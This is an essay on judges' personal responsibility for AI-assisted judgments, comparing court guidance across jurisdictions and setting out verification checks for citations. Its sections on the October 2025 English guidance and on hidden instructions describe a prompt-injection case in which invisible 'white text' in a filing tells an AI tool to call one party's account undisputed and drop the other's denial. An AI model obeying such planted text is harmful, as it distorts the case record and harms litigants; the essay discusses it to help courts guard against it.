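# Judges' personal responsibility for AI-assisted work and the duty to verify it

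## What the responsibility clauses say

Since late 2023, court systems in several countries have issued guidance on how judges may use generative AI, software that writes text in response to a typed request. Most of these documents contain a responsibility clause, under which judges remain accountable for everything issued in their name, whatever tools or staff helped produce it. Many add a duty to verify, which requires anyone using AI output to check it against reliable sources first. It is debatable whether such a rule can keep false material out of judgments or only determines who is blamed when it gets in.

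The clauses already apply to a fair amount of everyday work. For *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*, Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026) emailed a random sample of 502 of the 1,738 sitting US federal judges. A majority of the 112 who answered use AI at least occasionally, though with so few responses, judges interested in AI may well be overrepresented. Thomsen reports in *Most Federal Judges Have Used AI for Court Work, Study Finds* that roughly a third of respondents to the same survey allow AI in their chambers and nearly a quarter have no official policy on it.

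### How a judgment leaves chambers

Several people often work on a judgment. The judge's own office, called chambers, may include law clerks, assistants and interns. The parties file their arguments and evidence. A clerk researches the law and may write the judge a memorandum and the first draft of the decision. In routine matters, one party's lawyer may write the draft instead, as a proposed order for the judge to sign. The judge reads and corrects the text, someone checks the citations, the judge signs, and the court enters the decision on its public record. From then on it has legal effect, and other lawyers may cite it. Routines differ a good deal between chambers, and some judges write every word themselves.

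AI can be used at nearly any of these points, and the review before signature is the last chance for anyone in chambers to catch an error. In October 2025 two US federal judges, Henry Wingate in Mississippi and Julien Neals in New Jersey, acknowledged that members of their staff had used AI to draft orders with factual errors. The orders were issued in the judges' names, although both judges said the drafts had skipped their chambers' usual review, as Murph (2026) recounts in *Guardrails First*.

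Much of the guidance is a response to hallucinations, AI output that states something false as fact, such as a case or a quotation that does not exist. Courts define the term differently. The policy attached to the New York State Unified Court System's *Chief Administrative Judge Zayas Unveils Policy for AI Use* (2025) describes a hallucination as an insertion of "fictitious information". The guidance for England and Wales, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025), defines it more widely as "incorrect or misleading results", which covers a wrong account of what a real statute does. The difference matters for checking because looking up a citation exposes an invented case in a minute or so, but somebody has to read a real case to discover that the AI has described it wrongly.

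Assistance is help with finding, summarising or wording material where the judge still makes the decision. Delegation is letting someone or something else make a choice that belongs to the judge, regardless of who signs the result. In *Guidelines for the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Canadian Courts*, Felsky and Eltis (2024) give examples of assistance that they say do not count as judicial decision-making: asking a law clerk a legal question, having an assistant proofread a draft, running a spell-checker, and dictating to speech recognition software. A clerk's memorandum that recommends an outcome, or an AI summary that omits the losing side's best point, is much closer to delegation than any of these.

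### The English sentence and its surroundings

The judiciary of England and Wales issued its first AI guidance, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, 2023), on 12 December 2023. Under the heading "Take Responsibility", it states that "Judicial office holders are personally responsible for material which is produced in their name." It adds that judges have no general obligation to describe the research behind a judgment, and that generative AI could be a useful secondary tool if they follow the guidelines. Judges whose clerks or assistants use AI should discuss it with them. The duty to verify is under a separate heading, "Ensure accountability and accuracy", which says that information from an AI tool "must be checked before it is used or relied upon".

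Neither of those provisions has changed since, but much around them has. On 14 April 2025 the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary replaced the document with a new version under the same title. The judiciary added a glossary entry for hallucination, named judicial assistants and legal advisers in the list of staff covered, and announced that judges had a private AI tool, Microsoft's Copilot Chat, on their own devices. In 2023 it had advised judges to treat every AI tool as capable of making public whatever they typed into it. Although the judiciary was now supplying a tool itself, judges remained personally responsible for material produced with it, and the wording of that responsibility was unchanged.

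In the version of 8 October 2025, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary added a sentence directly after the core one: "Judges must always read the underlying documents." The passage then says that AI tools may assist but "cannot replace direct judicial engagement with evidence". Summarising large bodies of text is still listed as a potentially useful task, so judges can use AI summaries, but not as a substitute for the papers. The new sentence is also the first under "Take Responsibility" to state something a judge must do with the case itself. The drafters did not define "underlying documents". Because the next sentence refers to evidence, the phrase most naturally means the case papers. The accuracy heading is the more obvious place to look for guidance on suspicious citations.

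The same version warns about "white text", wording in a document that a computer can detect but a human reader cannot see. A party could use it to give instructions to any AI tool the judge uses on the file. This possibility, according to the guidance, "underscores the importance" of personal responsibility for anything produced in the judge's name. That inference makes more sense alongside the new reading requirement than on its own. A judge cannot be expected to spot invisible text, but one who has read the visible document has some chance of noticing if hidden instructions have made the AI's summary depart from it.

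The October version also makes smaller changes in the same direction. It warns that an AI tool may hallucinate the sources it cites and that wrong answers "are not infrequent", and it advises judges to check final research material against maintained authoritative legal sources. It drops the separate section on Copilot Chat and moves the advice on security, which previously had its own heading, under "Take Responsibility".

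### Eight texts compared

Other courts have used similar words for rather different purposes. The Canadian Judicial Council (2024) issued Felsky and Eltis's guidelines to raise awareness of risks and give judges a framework. In the United States, five judges and a professor of computer science and law published *Navigating AI in the Judiciary* (Dixon, Goddard and colleagues, 2025) through the Sedona Conference, a legal research institute, in February 2025. They made clear that they spoke only for themselves. Their phrase "produced in their name" matches the English phrase from fourteen months earlier.

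Other texts come from bodies with power over courts. Brazil's National Council of Justice, the Conselho Nacional de Justiça (2025), approved Resolution 615/2025 in February 2025, and the news site Itabira Online quoted the resolution's wording on responsibility. California's provision on judges' casework is in the Judicial Council of California's *Amendment to the California Rules of Court* (2025). The Administrative Office of the United States Courts (2025) described the federal courts' interim guidance in a letter to the Senate. The most recent text is a set of joint guidelines from Quebec's Court of Appeal, Superior Court, Court of Québec and municipal courts. CFJC Today's *Quebec courts say generative AI cannot replace judges' reasoning* (2026) reported their adoption in September 2026.

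| Text | Key words | Whom it covers | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| England and Wales, October 2025: Courts and Tribunals Judiciary | "personally responsible for material which is produced in their name" | Judges, magistrates and tribunal members, with their clerks and support staff | Official guidance |
| Canada, September 2024: Felsky and Eltis | "Judges hold exclusive responsibility for their judicial decisions" | Canadian judges; some parts address court administrators | Advice |
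| US judges generally, February 2025: Dixon and colleagues | "responsible for any orders, opinions, or other materials which are produced in their name" | Nobody formally; written for state and federal judges | The authors' advice |
| US federal courts, July 2025: Administrative Office of the United States Courts | "accountable for all work performed with the assistance of AI" (the letter's wording) | Federal judges, chambers staff and other court personnel | Interim suggestions |
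| New York, October 2025: New York State Unified Court System | "ultimate responsibility for the content of their opinions, orders, and other written materials" | All state court judges and employees | Binding internal policy |
| California, Standard 10.80, September 2025: Judicial Council of California | "should take reasonable steps to verify"; no responsibility sentence | Judges using AI in deciding cases | Nonbinding standard |
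| Brazil, Resolution 615/2025: Itabira Online | "permanecerá integralmente responsável" (will remain fully responsible) | All courts except the Supreme Federal Court | Administrative rule |
| Quebec, September 2026: CFJC Today | "No error can be attributed to the tool used" | Judges of the adopting courts | Joint court guidelines in mandatory terms |

Brazil and Quebec both hold judges fully responsible, in nearly the same words, but have opposite rules on drafting with AI. Itabira Online reports that Brazilian judges may have generative AI write draft decisions, as long as they then interpret, verify and revise them. The Quebec courts forbid AI to draft the reasoning or the findings on evidence. Quebec's judges may use it to correct, rephrase or translate text they have already written, to do some administrative work, and to locate information within specified sources. This contrast suggests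 that judges can learn very little from the responsibility clause alone about how much work to hand over to AI.

Legal force varies just as much, and in California it depends on the kind of work a judge is doing. Rule 10.430 required every state court that does not ban generative AI to adopt a policy by 15 December 2025, and the policy must require reasonable steps to verify AI material. The policy covers staff for any purpose, but judges only for work outside their adjudicative role, such as writing a budget memo. For adjudicative work, such as drafting a ruling, Standard 10.80 says that judges "should" verify AI material. Rule 1.5 in the Judicial Council of California's *California Rules of Court 2026* (2026) defines "should" as expressing "a preference or a nonbinding recommendation".

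California's Artificial Intelligence Task Force gave the reason for this in a June 2025 report, reproduced with the Information Technology Advisory Committee's *Minutes of Open Meeting* (2025). Six commenters on the proposal wanted a complete ban on AI in adjudicative tasks such as writing opinions. The task force replied that the state's Code of Judicial Ethics already bars judges from giving up their responsibility to decide cases personally, and so "likely" bars them from having AI decide issues or write their opinions. It preferred to leave the details to the Supreme Court's ethics committees. A detailed ban also looked hard to write, because one commenter's wording, against AI in any task that might affect the substance of a decision, would have covered ordinary legal research tools and even some grammar checkers. On this account, the nonbinding standard relies on binding ethical rules,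 although the word "likely" leaves some doubt about how far those rules reach.

New York's policy takes a stricter form. It applies to every judge and court employee, limits them to approved AI products, requires them to complete training first, and requires anyone who produces content with generative AI to review it thoroughly. Its sentence on responsibility, however, appears under "Guiding Principles" as an example of what the rules of judicial conduct already require. The New York State Bar Association's *AI and the Courts* likewise finds that the policy largely reflects existing ethical obligations. Brazil's resolution is a formal rule, though Ramos, in *Resolução n. 615/2025 do Conselho Nacional de Justiça sobre Inteligência Artificial*, classes it as administrative and argues that such resolutions still influence how judges reason. The resolution replaced one from 2020, as Tamer (2025)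 notes in *Regulação da inteligência artificial no Judiciário brasileiro*.

Kerala, in southern India, has a stricter policy than most. Bar and Bench's *In a first, Kerala High Court issues policy for use of AI* reports that it forbids the state's district judges and their staff from using AI to arrive at findings, reliefs, orders or judgments. Telangana Today's *AI tools not for decision making* (2025) adds that the policy includes penalties for violations.

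The Canadian Judicial Council's guidelines carry no penalties, but eleven Canadian courts told Canadian Lawyer that the guidelines influence how their judges approach generative AI. Only three said they had rules for law clerks, who in many chambers do much of the research and drafting for which AI is likely to be used.

### Where the US federal guidance stands

Federal judges in the United States work under interim AI guidance whose text the public has never seen. An AI task force of judges, court executives and staff wrote it, and the judiciary circulated it internally on 31 July 2025. Robert Conrad, director of the Administrative Office, described its contents in a letter of 21 October 2025 to Senator Charles Grassley, who had been asking about the Wingate and Neals orders. According to Conrad, the guidance cautions against delegating core judicial functions to AI, urges extreme caution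 with novel legal questions, and recommends that users independently verify all AI-generated content. Conrad called the contents "suggestions" and "temporary guideposts", and MeriTalk's *Federal Courts Launch AI Task Force to Draft New Guidance* describes them as voluntary.

They were still in place and still unpublished in September 2026. Sidney Thomas, the federal appeals judge who chairs the task force, gave an update after that month's meeting of the Judicial Conference, the federal courts' policy-making body. Reuters reported the update, and InternetUA's *Судова система США готує нові правила використання ШІ* (2026) relayed it in Ukrainian. The task force's 24 members have identified more than 60 issues, from information security to probation work, and have prepared 30 recommendations, including the July 2025 guidance. Thomas expects more within the next year, and the matter should then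 go on the Judicial Conference's agenda. Misuse of AI was among the main topics at the September meeting, according to Law360's *AI Flubs, More Secure PACER Get Judiciary Forum Spotlight*.

Thomas gave modest examples of AI already in use. The Ninth Circuit, where people without lawyers filed 49% of appeals in the previous year, uses AI to turn handwritten filings into readable text. Three appeals courts use it to check filings against local technical rules. Judge Jeffrey Sutton of the Sixth Circuit stressed that the software there does not reject appeals; the clerk's office uses the results to ask for corrected documents. These uses are all assistance as defined above, and they raise few of the difficulties of an AI-drafted opinion.

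In the meantime, each of the 94 federal districts is responsible for its own AI policy, Judge Xavier Rodriguez of Texas says in Law360's *As Judicial AI Use Gains Steam, Training Lags* (2026). At the end of 2026, a federal judge therefore has the voluntary national text, any policy the district has adopted, and any rules the judge has made for chambers. Nearly a quarter of the judges surveyed have no official policy for their chambers.

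### Three meanings of "responsible"

The drafters of these texts use "responsible" and its relatives in at least three senses, and they seldom mark which one they intend.

Sometimes "responsibility" means a duty to take care beforehand. Dixon and colleagues write that judges are responsible for what appears in their name, and that "accordingly" someone must always verify it when AI has played a part. California's Standard 10.80 concerns only care, and it extends to AI material that others prepare on the judge's behalf. A judge can meet a duty of this kind and still issue a decision that contains a mistake. For example, a judge who took reasonable steps but missed one false quotation out of sixty has done what the standard recommends.

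Quebec's sentence about the tool concerns answerability, which means having to explain a decision and bear the consequences if it is wrong. Checking the work, however thoroughly, does not remove this responsibility, because it attaches to the result. Courts also differ over who is answerable. The English clause is about judges personally. Conrad's letter extends accountability to everyone in the judiciary who uses AI and to those who approve its use, and New York holds every user accountable for the final work product while keeping "ultimate" responsibility for the judge. A clerk who pastes in an invented case would be accountable under the federal and New York texts but not under the English clause, though the English guidance as a whole applies to clerks too. The English guidance, the New York policy and the California standard set no penalties of their own. They leave errors to ordinary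 appeals and judicial discipline.

Felsky and Eltis use "exclusive" in yet another way, to mean that the decision must be the judge's own. In their preamble, "exclusive" responsibility leads directly to the rule that no judge may delegate decision-making authority to a law clerk, an assistant or a computer program. New York pairs its clause with a similar ban on delegating to "any other person or entity". The idea is older than generative AI. The Canadian preamble opens by quoting a 2019 report of New York's Commission on Judicial Conduct, which investigates complaints against the state's judges, on exercising judicial power "without undue or unauthorized reliance upon non-judges".

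A judge can be responsible in one of these senses and not in another. Suppose a judge asks a chatbot whether to grant an injunction, is persuaded by its answer, checks that every authority in the draft order is real and accurately described, and signs. The judge has taken care over accuracy and will answer for the order. But if the chatbot in effect made the choice, the order breaches the Canadian and New York rules against delegation, and nobody reading it could tell. Suppose another judge decides alone after a full hearing, lets a clerk use AI to write up the reasons, and signs without reading them. That judge made the decision, but didn't catch a case in the reasons that the AI had invented.

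The English sentence of 2023 fits all three senses. Read alone, its most natural meaning is answerability. The reading requirement of October 2025 gives more support to the other two senses, since a judge who has read the evidence is better placed to catch errors and to reach an independent view.

The Canadian guidelines, by Felsky and Eltis, ask for verification "to the greatest extent possible – if at all possible", and a footnote warns that human checking may become unachievable as AI models develop. If that happens, a judge could remain answerable for material that no one in chambers was able to check.

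## The view that answering for the result is enough

The simplest reading of a responsibility clause is that courts need nothing else, so a judge who signs a decision and accepts the consequences if it is wrong may use any tool to help produce it. Colin Birss, then a Court of Appeal judge in England, gave the best-known example in 2023, before the English judiciary had issued any guidance on AI. He told a Law Society conference that he had asked ChatGPT to summarise an area of law and had put the resulting paragraph in a judgment. He said it was "jolly useful". *The UK Courts and Tribunals Judiciary Issues Guidance to Judicial Office Holders* (Brown and Spence, 2024) reports that he stressed he was "taking full personal responsibility" for the judgment and was not trying to give that responsibility to anyone else.

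Birss already knew what the paragraph should contain. ChatGPT had done a task he was about to do himself, and he "could recognise an answer as being acceptable". If the answer had been bad, he could have discarded it and written his own, losing a few minutes. A commentary in the Law Society Gazette called this an early blueprint for responsible use because he picked a suitable task, could verify the output from his own expertise, and stayed accountable for it.

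By 2025 Birss had turned the same idea into a general limit, in remarks that Lee quotes in *Seven key insights*. He inferred from the English responsibility clause that AI can remind a judge of something forgotten, but is "a poor and unsafe tool" for a question whose answer the judge does not know and could not recognise as correct. If he is right, nobody has to list the permitted tasks, because judges who expect to answer for a mistake will avoid tasks where they couldn't spot one. But this assumes that judges will be cautious, and Birss's own caution is little evidence that others share it. Judges can also fail to spot a mistake in an area they partly know. A summary may be right in every sentence and still omit a recent exception, and a judge who half remembers the area may not notice the omission.

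Birss became Chancellor of the High Court in November 2025, and the uses he has described since then carry less risk. After finishing a judgment, he asks the judiciary's secure version of Copilot to find internal inconsistencies. He doesn't always agree with the results, but he has clarified some wording because of them, as Rozenberg recounts in *Judging AI*. He ignores bad suggestions, and the judgment stays as it was.

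Other judges use AI to suggest which details to remove from a judgment before publication, so that readers cannot identify the people in it. New Law Journal's *Chancellor sets out AI use on the Bench* (2026) reports that the tool has picked out facts that would identify someone only when read together. Birss said that the judge is responsible for the final version here too. A judge who relies on the tool for this task takes a greater risk than Birss does with his consistency check, because an identifying detail that both the judge and the tool miss will be published.

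### A tribunal judge says what he did

English judges generally need not describe their preparatory work, but Christopher McNall, a judge in the Tax Chamber of the First-tier Tribunal, did so in an August 2025 decision. The eleven appeals before him concerned capital gains tax on offshore trusts, with about £15 million at stake. The taxpayers wanted HMRC, the UK tax authority, to disclose more documents, and both sides agreed that he could decide the application without a hearing.

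McNall (2025), in *VP Evans & Ors v The Commissioners for HMRC*, wrote that he had used AI mainly to summarise the documents. He treated the summaries as a first draft, satisfied himself that they were accurate, and did no legal research with AI. He thought the application suited this approach because the arguments were entirely in writing and he had no witness's honesty to assess. He cited as authority a 2024 practice direction from the Senior President of Tribunals, which calls for full use of "any tools and techniques that are available" to help produce decisions swiftly. He also took responsibility for the decision, writing that it "has my name at the end", that he was the decision-maker, and that the weighing of the arguments had been "entirely mine".

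The decision gives some support to that last claim. McNall noticed that the taxpayers held eight documents from 2002 that were missing from HMRC's list. He ordered HMRC to search again for tax returns and forms, and refused the taxpayers' request for its internal papers. He narrowed their request for correspondence, deliberately taking a middle course between two polarised positions. This suggests he had thought about the dispute. However, readers have only his word that he checked the summaries, and an argument missing from a summary could easily be missing from the decision as well.

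Senior judges expect the courts to use AI much more. Lord Briggs of the UK Supreme Court discussed the Evans decision in a May 2026 speech, *AI and Civil Justice*. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, he thinks it "inevitable" that AI will have to come to the rescue of overstretched judges and court staff. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Judiciary*, Vos (2026) expects AI to be used in every aspect of judges' work, but thinks people should give up a human decision only with their informed consent.

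### Why leave the method to the judge?

A rule about who is responsible for the result stays current when the technology changes. McNall could apply the practice direction to AI without amendment because it covered "any tools". More specific advice can go wrong quickly. UK Human Rights Blog's *The Latest Judicial Guidance on AI* (2025) summarised the English guidance of October 2025, including its warning that public chatbots remember every question and may use it in answering other people. The blog soon added an update after an AI expert wrote in to say that the warning might be inaccurate, but the author could not settle the point. The rule that judges are responsible for their judgments holds however chatbots store data.

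However, a rule this general does not help judges with the particular problems of a new tool. A judge reading an advocate's draft knows which side it will favour and reads it with that in mind. An AI summary is not written for a client, so its mistakes may favour either side or neither.

Another argument for this view rests on judicial independence, though the view's defenders seldom spell it out. Judges are supposed to decide free of pressure from governments, litigants and other judges. If court administrators could dictate how a judge reads, researches and drafts, they might influence what the judge decides. A duty to report every step would also let the losing side's lawyers see the judge's private deliberation and attack the judge's notes instead of the reasons. McNall described his methods because he thought it appropriate "in this case", without accepting any duty to do so. Birss said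 of the changes Copilot proposes to his drafts, "What I choose to do with the proposals is up to me."

This argument is stronger against intrusive rules than against modest ones. A requirement to look up every citation favours neither party and leaves the judge free to decide either way. English judges already accept limits on their tools, since the judiciary tells them not to use public AI systems unless they are known to be secure. Independence might even justify more rules, because a government department that helps build the software judges use to read their cases could also influence them, without anyone intending it. New Law Journal reports that one of the two secure systems available to English judges grew out of work by the courts service and the Ministry of Justice.

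Ownership also makes it clear who answers for an error. When a judge, two clerks and a chatbot have all worked on a text, a litigant harmed by an error might otherwise have to find out which of them introduced it. In May 2026, Birss described the idea of a judge apologising for citing a case that doesn't exist and blaming the AI as "obviously ridiculous", according to Law360's *AI Makes My Judgments Better, Justice Birss Says* (2026). A losing party appeals against the decision without having to prove who or what wrote the faulty paragraph. This is probably the best of these arguments, because it holds even when nobody in chambers can reconstruct what happened. But it depends on somebody noticing the error, and the party who gained from it has little reason to point it out.

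### Signing what other people wrote

Judges were issuing text drafted by their clerks long before generative AI. Drafts by the winning party's lawyer are a harder case because that lawyer, unlike a clerk, works for one side. If a judge can take responsibility for even those drafts by signing them, it is difficult to see why a judge couldn't do the same with drafts from a clerk or a chatbot.

The leading American case began in 1975, when Bessemer City, North Carolina, hired a man as its recreation director. Anderson, a schoolteacher and the only woman among the eight applicants, sued for sex discrimination. After a two-day trial, the judge issued a short memorandum in her favour and asked her lawyer to draft fuller findings. The lawyer sent a long draft, the city objected in detail, the lawyer replied, and the judge then issued his findings. A federal appeals court thought the way he had prepared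 the opinion justified close scrutiny of the record, and it reversed him.

In *Anderson v. City of Bessemer City*, the Supreme Court reinstated the trial judge's decision. Justice White (1985) criticised judges who adopt a winning party's findings word for word, and acknowledged that lawyers who know they have won may exaggerate. But he wrote that such findings "are those of the court", so an appeals court may overturn them as clearly erroneous only if it is firmly convinced of a mistake.

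White had further reasons to trust the findings in this case. The trial judge had set the framework in his memorandum, the city had used its chance to respond, and the final text differed considerably from the lawyer's draft. The Court saw no reason to doubt that the findings represented "the judge's own considered conclusions". These facts weaken the case as support for the view that a signature is enough. White's remark about verbatim adoption settles how strictly an appeals court reviews copied findings, and the Court did not have to decide what happens when a judge signs a draft without thinking about it.

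The Supreme Court of Canada came closer to that problem in 2013. Eric Cojocaru suffered permanent brain damage when his mother's uterus ruptured before his birth. The trial judge held three doctors, a nurse and the hospital liable and awarded $4 million. In his 368-paragraph judgment, he reproduced 321 paragraphs of the family's closing submissions without acknowledgement. British Columbia's Court of Appeal ordered a new trial because it was not satisfied that he had reached his own conclusions, according to the summary published with *Cojocaru v. British Columbia Women's Hospital and Health Center et al* (2013).

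The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed about the copying. Chief Justice Beverley McLachlin began with the presumption that judges do the job they have sworn to do. To rebut it, a party needs cogent evidence that would lead a reasonable person who knew the circumstances to conclude that the judge had not considered the issues. Copying can be part of that evidence but is not enough by itself. Slaw's *Judicial Copying in Reasons for Judgment Isn't Wrong of Itself* (2013) reproduces passages in which McLachlin explained that a judge may take the facts, the law and the arguments from a party's brief and still assess everything impartially. Acknowledging the source would not have helped much, because it does not show whether the judge thought about the passage. She mentioned paragraphs borrowed from "a helpful law clerk" as an accepted part of appellate judgments. The presumption stood because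 the trial judge had rejected some of the family's submissions, stated his final conclusions in his own words and changed the damages they asked for.

The Supreme Court found serious errors in his judgment, including findings that certain acts had caused the injury when the evidence showed no such connection. It dismissed the claims against four of the five defendants and left one doctor liable for failing to explain the risk of rupture properly. Supporters of the ownership view can say that the system worked, since appeal judges corrected the errors whether or not copying had caused them. But correcting the 2009 trial judgment took two appeals and about four years.

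English judges were less relaxed about copying in *Crinion v IG Markets*, also decided in May 2013. The trial judge had taken the winning side's closing speech as a Word document, modified it and circulated it as his judgment. UK Human Rights Blog's *Electronic plagiarism?* (2013) says the harm was that he appeared not to have really engaged with the losing side. The Court of Appeal let the result stand because it could find enough reasoning on the losers' case. But Stephen Sedley, one of the appeal judges, called the practice "unacceptable" even where the text reflects what the judge thinks, because a judgment exists largely to explain to the losers why they lost. New Law Journal's digest, *IG Markets Ltd v Crinion and another* (2013), adds that judges who borrow extensively must make clear that they have considered the opposing submissions and exercised independent judgment.

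Some decisions fail that test. In *Medpro Healthcare v HMRC* (2025), the Upper Tribunal found that a First-tier Tribunal decision had copied from the parties' written arguments without showing any independent judgment. This was one of four legal errors for which it allowed the taxpayers' appeal (Williams, 2025, *Upper Tribunal grants taxpayers permission to bring late appeals*). McNall quoted *Medpro* in the Evans decision a few weeks later, when explaining why his own use of AI was acceptable. So even for text written by people, a signature creates only a presumption that the judge did the thinking, which a litigant can defeat with good enough evidence.

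Such evidence is much easier to find when the judge has copied from a party. The losing side in *Cojocaru* and *Crinion* had the winner's submissions and could compare them with the judgment. Sedley remarked that information technology had made the copying "embarrassingly easy to demonstrate". A litigant who suspects that a chatbot wrote the reasons has no source text to compare them with, and an English judge need not explain how the text was produced. Bessemer City also had the chance to attack the draft findings before the judge issued his own, whereas neither side normally sees an AI draft. The older cases are good authority that judges can adopt someone else's words as their own, but the litigants had protections that may be missing when AI drafts the judgment.

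### Clerks and AI systems

Critics of the clerk analogy point out that clerks are answerable too. A judge can ask why a memorandum relies on a particular case, and the clerk can check the notes and explain. The judge can train a clerk who makes mistakes and dismiss one who keeps making them. Clerks know this, and they have reputations to protect. An AI system has no job to lose, and although it will produce an explanation on request, this is also generated text and may not describe how the first answer arose. The judge can do little except rephrase the request or stop using the tool. On this argument, it was reasonable for judges to sign clerks' drafts partly because clerks were answerable themselves.

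Defenders of the ownership view reply that the judge's responsibility never depended on the clerk being answerable. Litigants do not choose the clerk, usually do not know who drafted what, and cannot appeal against a clerk's memorandum. A judge whose clerk was careless or has since left answers for the order as fully as one whose clerk was excellent. Dismissing the clerk may improve the next order, but it does not help the party who lost because of this one. Birss himself treats help from clerks and help from AI as comparable. He said in May 2026 that clerks and assistants can check a judgment much as AI does, only more slowly.

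The reply is right about who answers for the result, but less convincing about why a judge should trust a draft enough to sign it. A judge trusts a good clerk because they have worked together for months and the judge knows the clerk is afraid of getting it wrong. A judge using AI needs other grounds for trust. Birss already knew the law he was asking about, and McNall checked the summaries. A judge with a crowded list and an unfamiliar area of law may have neither the knowledge nor the time to do the same, and is also the judge most tempted by a quick AI draft.

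## The view that responsibility requires specified checks

Birss could judge ChatGPT's paragraph because he already knew the law it covered. A judge new to an area of law has to check the draft against other sources, and a responsibility clause does not specify which sources to use or when to stop checking. On this view, making judges "personally responsible" means little until a rule also specifies the checks they must make.

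Williams (2026) argues this in detail in *From Process to Evidence*. He found that New York's rules, policies and ethics guidance on AI repeatedly call for people to review AI output but don't specify how much review a given tool and task needs. One of his examples is *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a Mississippi federal case from June 2026. A law firm had a written policy requiring independent verification of AI output, but one of its lawyers filed hallucinations anyway. Williams blames the vagueness of the policy. That is generous to the lawyer, who might have skipped a precise check too, but a precise rule at least makes clear what the lawyer failed to do.

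### What the standards ask for

The English duty to verify requires a judge to check AI output before using it. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary also lists what can go wrong, including invented quotations, misleading statements about how the law might apply, and factual errors. A careful reader could put together most of a checklist from this, but the guidance doesn't provide one. It also doesn't specify whether a judge must read each case or may stop after finding the citation in a database.

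The US federal guidance, as the Administrative Office of the United States Courts describes it, is broader and recommends that users "independently verify all" AI output. "Independently" presumably rules out asking the same chatbot whether it was right. "All" is hard to take literally, because it would include even punctuation corrections to a finished order.

California's Standard 10.80 calls for "reasonable steps", so the effort can vary with the stakes, but a judge may only find out what was reasonable after something has gone wrong. The standard also mentions only accuracy, whereas the state's model policy, as California Courts summarise it, requires users to review AI material for completeness too. The gap is odd because the standard covers judges' rulings, where an omission can do more harm than in most administrative documents.

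Rules for lawyers are becoming more specific. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) reports that Texas has proposed requiring anyone who signs a filing to represent that its citations, quotations and holdings are not fabricated, and that California's State Bar has proposed requiring lawyers to verify that authorities exist and are accurate. A Florida rule quoted in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) requires filers to verify that their authorities "exist and are accurately cited". Florida lawyers therefore know that they must look up the cases they cite, while California judges have to infer that duty.

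Gerald Lebovits, a New York trial judge, wrote an informal checklist for the New York State Bar Association in August 2026. He tells judges and litigators to confirm all cited material, even familiar legal standards. He also tells them to check that the leading cases are included, that the opinion addresses the arguments and facts in the record, and that the document is internally consistent and sounds like its author.

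False citations can also reach a judge in a party's brief. According to *Commit or Abstain?*, a public tracker of AI hallucinations in court has 2,203 entries, 1,264 of them from 2026. English judges may ask lawyers to confirm that they have checked their citations. But California's Standard 10.80 applies to judges using generative AI, so a judge who never uses it and copies a false citation from a brief has probably not breached the standard, even though the order is just as wrong as if the judge's own AI tool had supplied the citation. Lebovits points out that clerks' drafts have always needed verifying too. If the aim is to keep false material out of judgments, it makes more sense to check every citation than to check only those from the judge's own AI tool.

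### Six checks on one citation

Suppose a landlord wants to evict a tenant, Ms Reyes, who fell behind on her rent. A clerk uses AI to help draft the order. The draft says that a landlord who accepts late rent "waives the right to evict", and cites page 14 of a 2011 appeal decision, *Marsh v. Tolland Properties*. It finds that the landlord accepted a payment from Reyes on 3 May and concludes that she can stay. The people, the case and the law are fictional, but the example illustrates kinds of error that do occur.

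**Does the source exist?** The clerk enters the citation in a legal database, and *Marsh* comes up under the right name. Software can do this almost unaided, and it can also catch a citation that belongs to another case. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) describes a lawyer who cited a Pennsylvania decision under a database number belonging to an unrelated case from a federal court in New York. A failed search does not prove that a case is invented, because free American databases have gaps. In the paper's tests, 132 correct citations returned nothing from CourtListener, a free collection of US court opinions, and one AI model wrongly flagged two-thirds of them as false. A successful search can also mislead, because judgments about hallucinations often name the invented cases, and legal databases have had to decide how to display them, as UNC Law Library discusses.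 The clerk should therefore open *Marsh* itself.

**Is the quotation exact?** On page 14, the clerk finds that the court wrote "may waive the right to evict", so the AI has turned a possibility into a rule. A text search finds this kind of error in seconds if the database holds the full opinion. Page references are harder for software to check because many free copies lack the official page numbers. An AI system that Liu and colleagues built on GPT-5 caught 95% of altered quotations but only 53% of wrong page references.

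**Does the source support the proposition?** Someone has to read *Marsh* to answer this. The landlord in that case knew about the missed rent and took the money without reserving any rights. The court relied on both facts, so the case supports a narrower rule than the one in the draft. A lookup tool would not catch the mismatch, because the case is real and on topic.

In *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant*, Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026) give the example of someone who has lost a federal civil case against the Department of Veterans Affairs and asks an AI tool whether there are 30 days to appeal. The tool's answer is yes, with a citation to a real rule that sets a 30-day deadline. But another part of the same rule allows 60 days when a federal agency is a party, so the answer is wrong for this person.

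**Is it still good law?** A citator is a service that lists later decisions citing a case and flags any that overrule or criticise it. Suppose it shows a warning next to *Marsh*, because a 2019 statute lets landlords accept late rent under a written notice without losing the right to evict. Someone still has to read the statute and find out whether this landlord sent such a notice. CourtListener has no information on whether a precedent is still good law, so chambers will usually need a commercial subscription for this check.

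**Did the draft leave out contrary authority?** Suppose that in 2022 the state's highest court held that a landlord does not accept rent merely by receiving an automatic bank transfer. The opinion never mentions *Marsh*, so the citator doesn't list it, and nothing in the draft points to it. Williams distinguishes errors in the output from errors of omission, which people can find only by redoing the work they gave to the AI. Judges have an advantage over most users here, because the losing side has usually cited its best cases and the clerk can compare the draft with both briefs. That comparison is less useful when a party has no lawyer or when both lawyers missed the case.

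**Do the stated facts match the record?** The bank statements in the file show Reyes's money arriving on 3 May and going back to her on 5 May. Citation software does not examine the evidence, so someone has to read the file to notice a discrepancy. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) describes a way to help human reviewers by showing them what an AI summary of sworn testimony has omitted or stated without support.

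The draft decided the case in Reyes's favour, but after all six checks she may well lose. A clerk who stopped after looking up *Marsh* would have found nothing wrong with the draft.

### Hidden instructions

A citation check misses white text for much the same reason it misses an omission, because it covers only the citations that appear in the draft. Suppose the landlord's side adds an invisible line to a witness statement, telling any AI tool to describe the landlord's account as undisputed. The judge sees an ordinary page, but the tool processes the hidden line with the rest and may leave Reyes's denial out of its summary. An order based on that summary could cite ten real cases, quote them all correctly, and still misstate what the parties disagree about.

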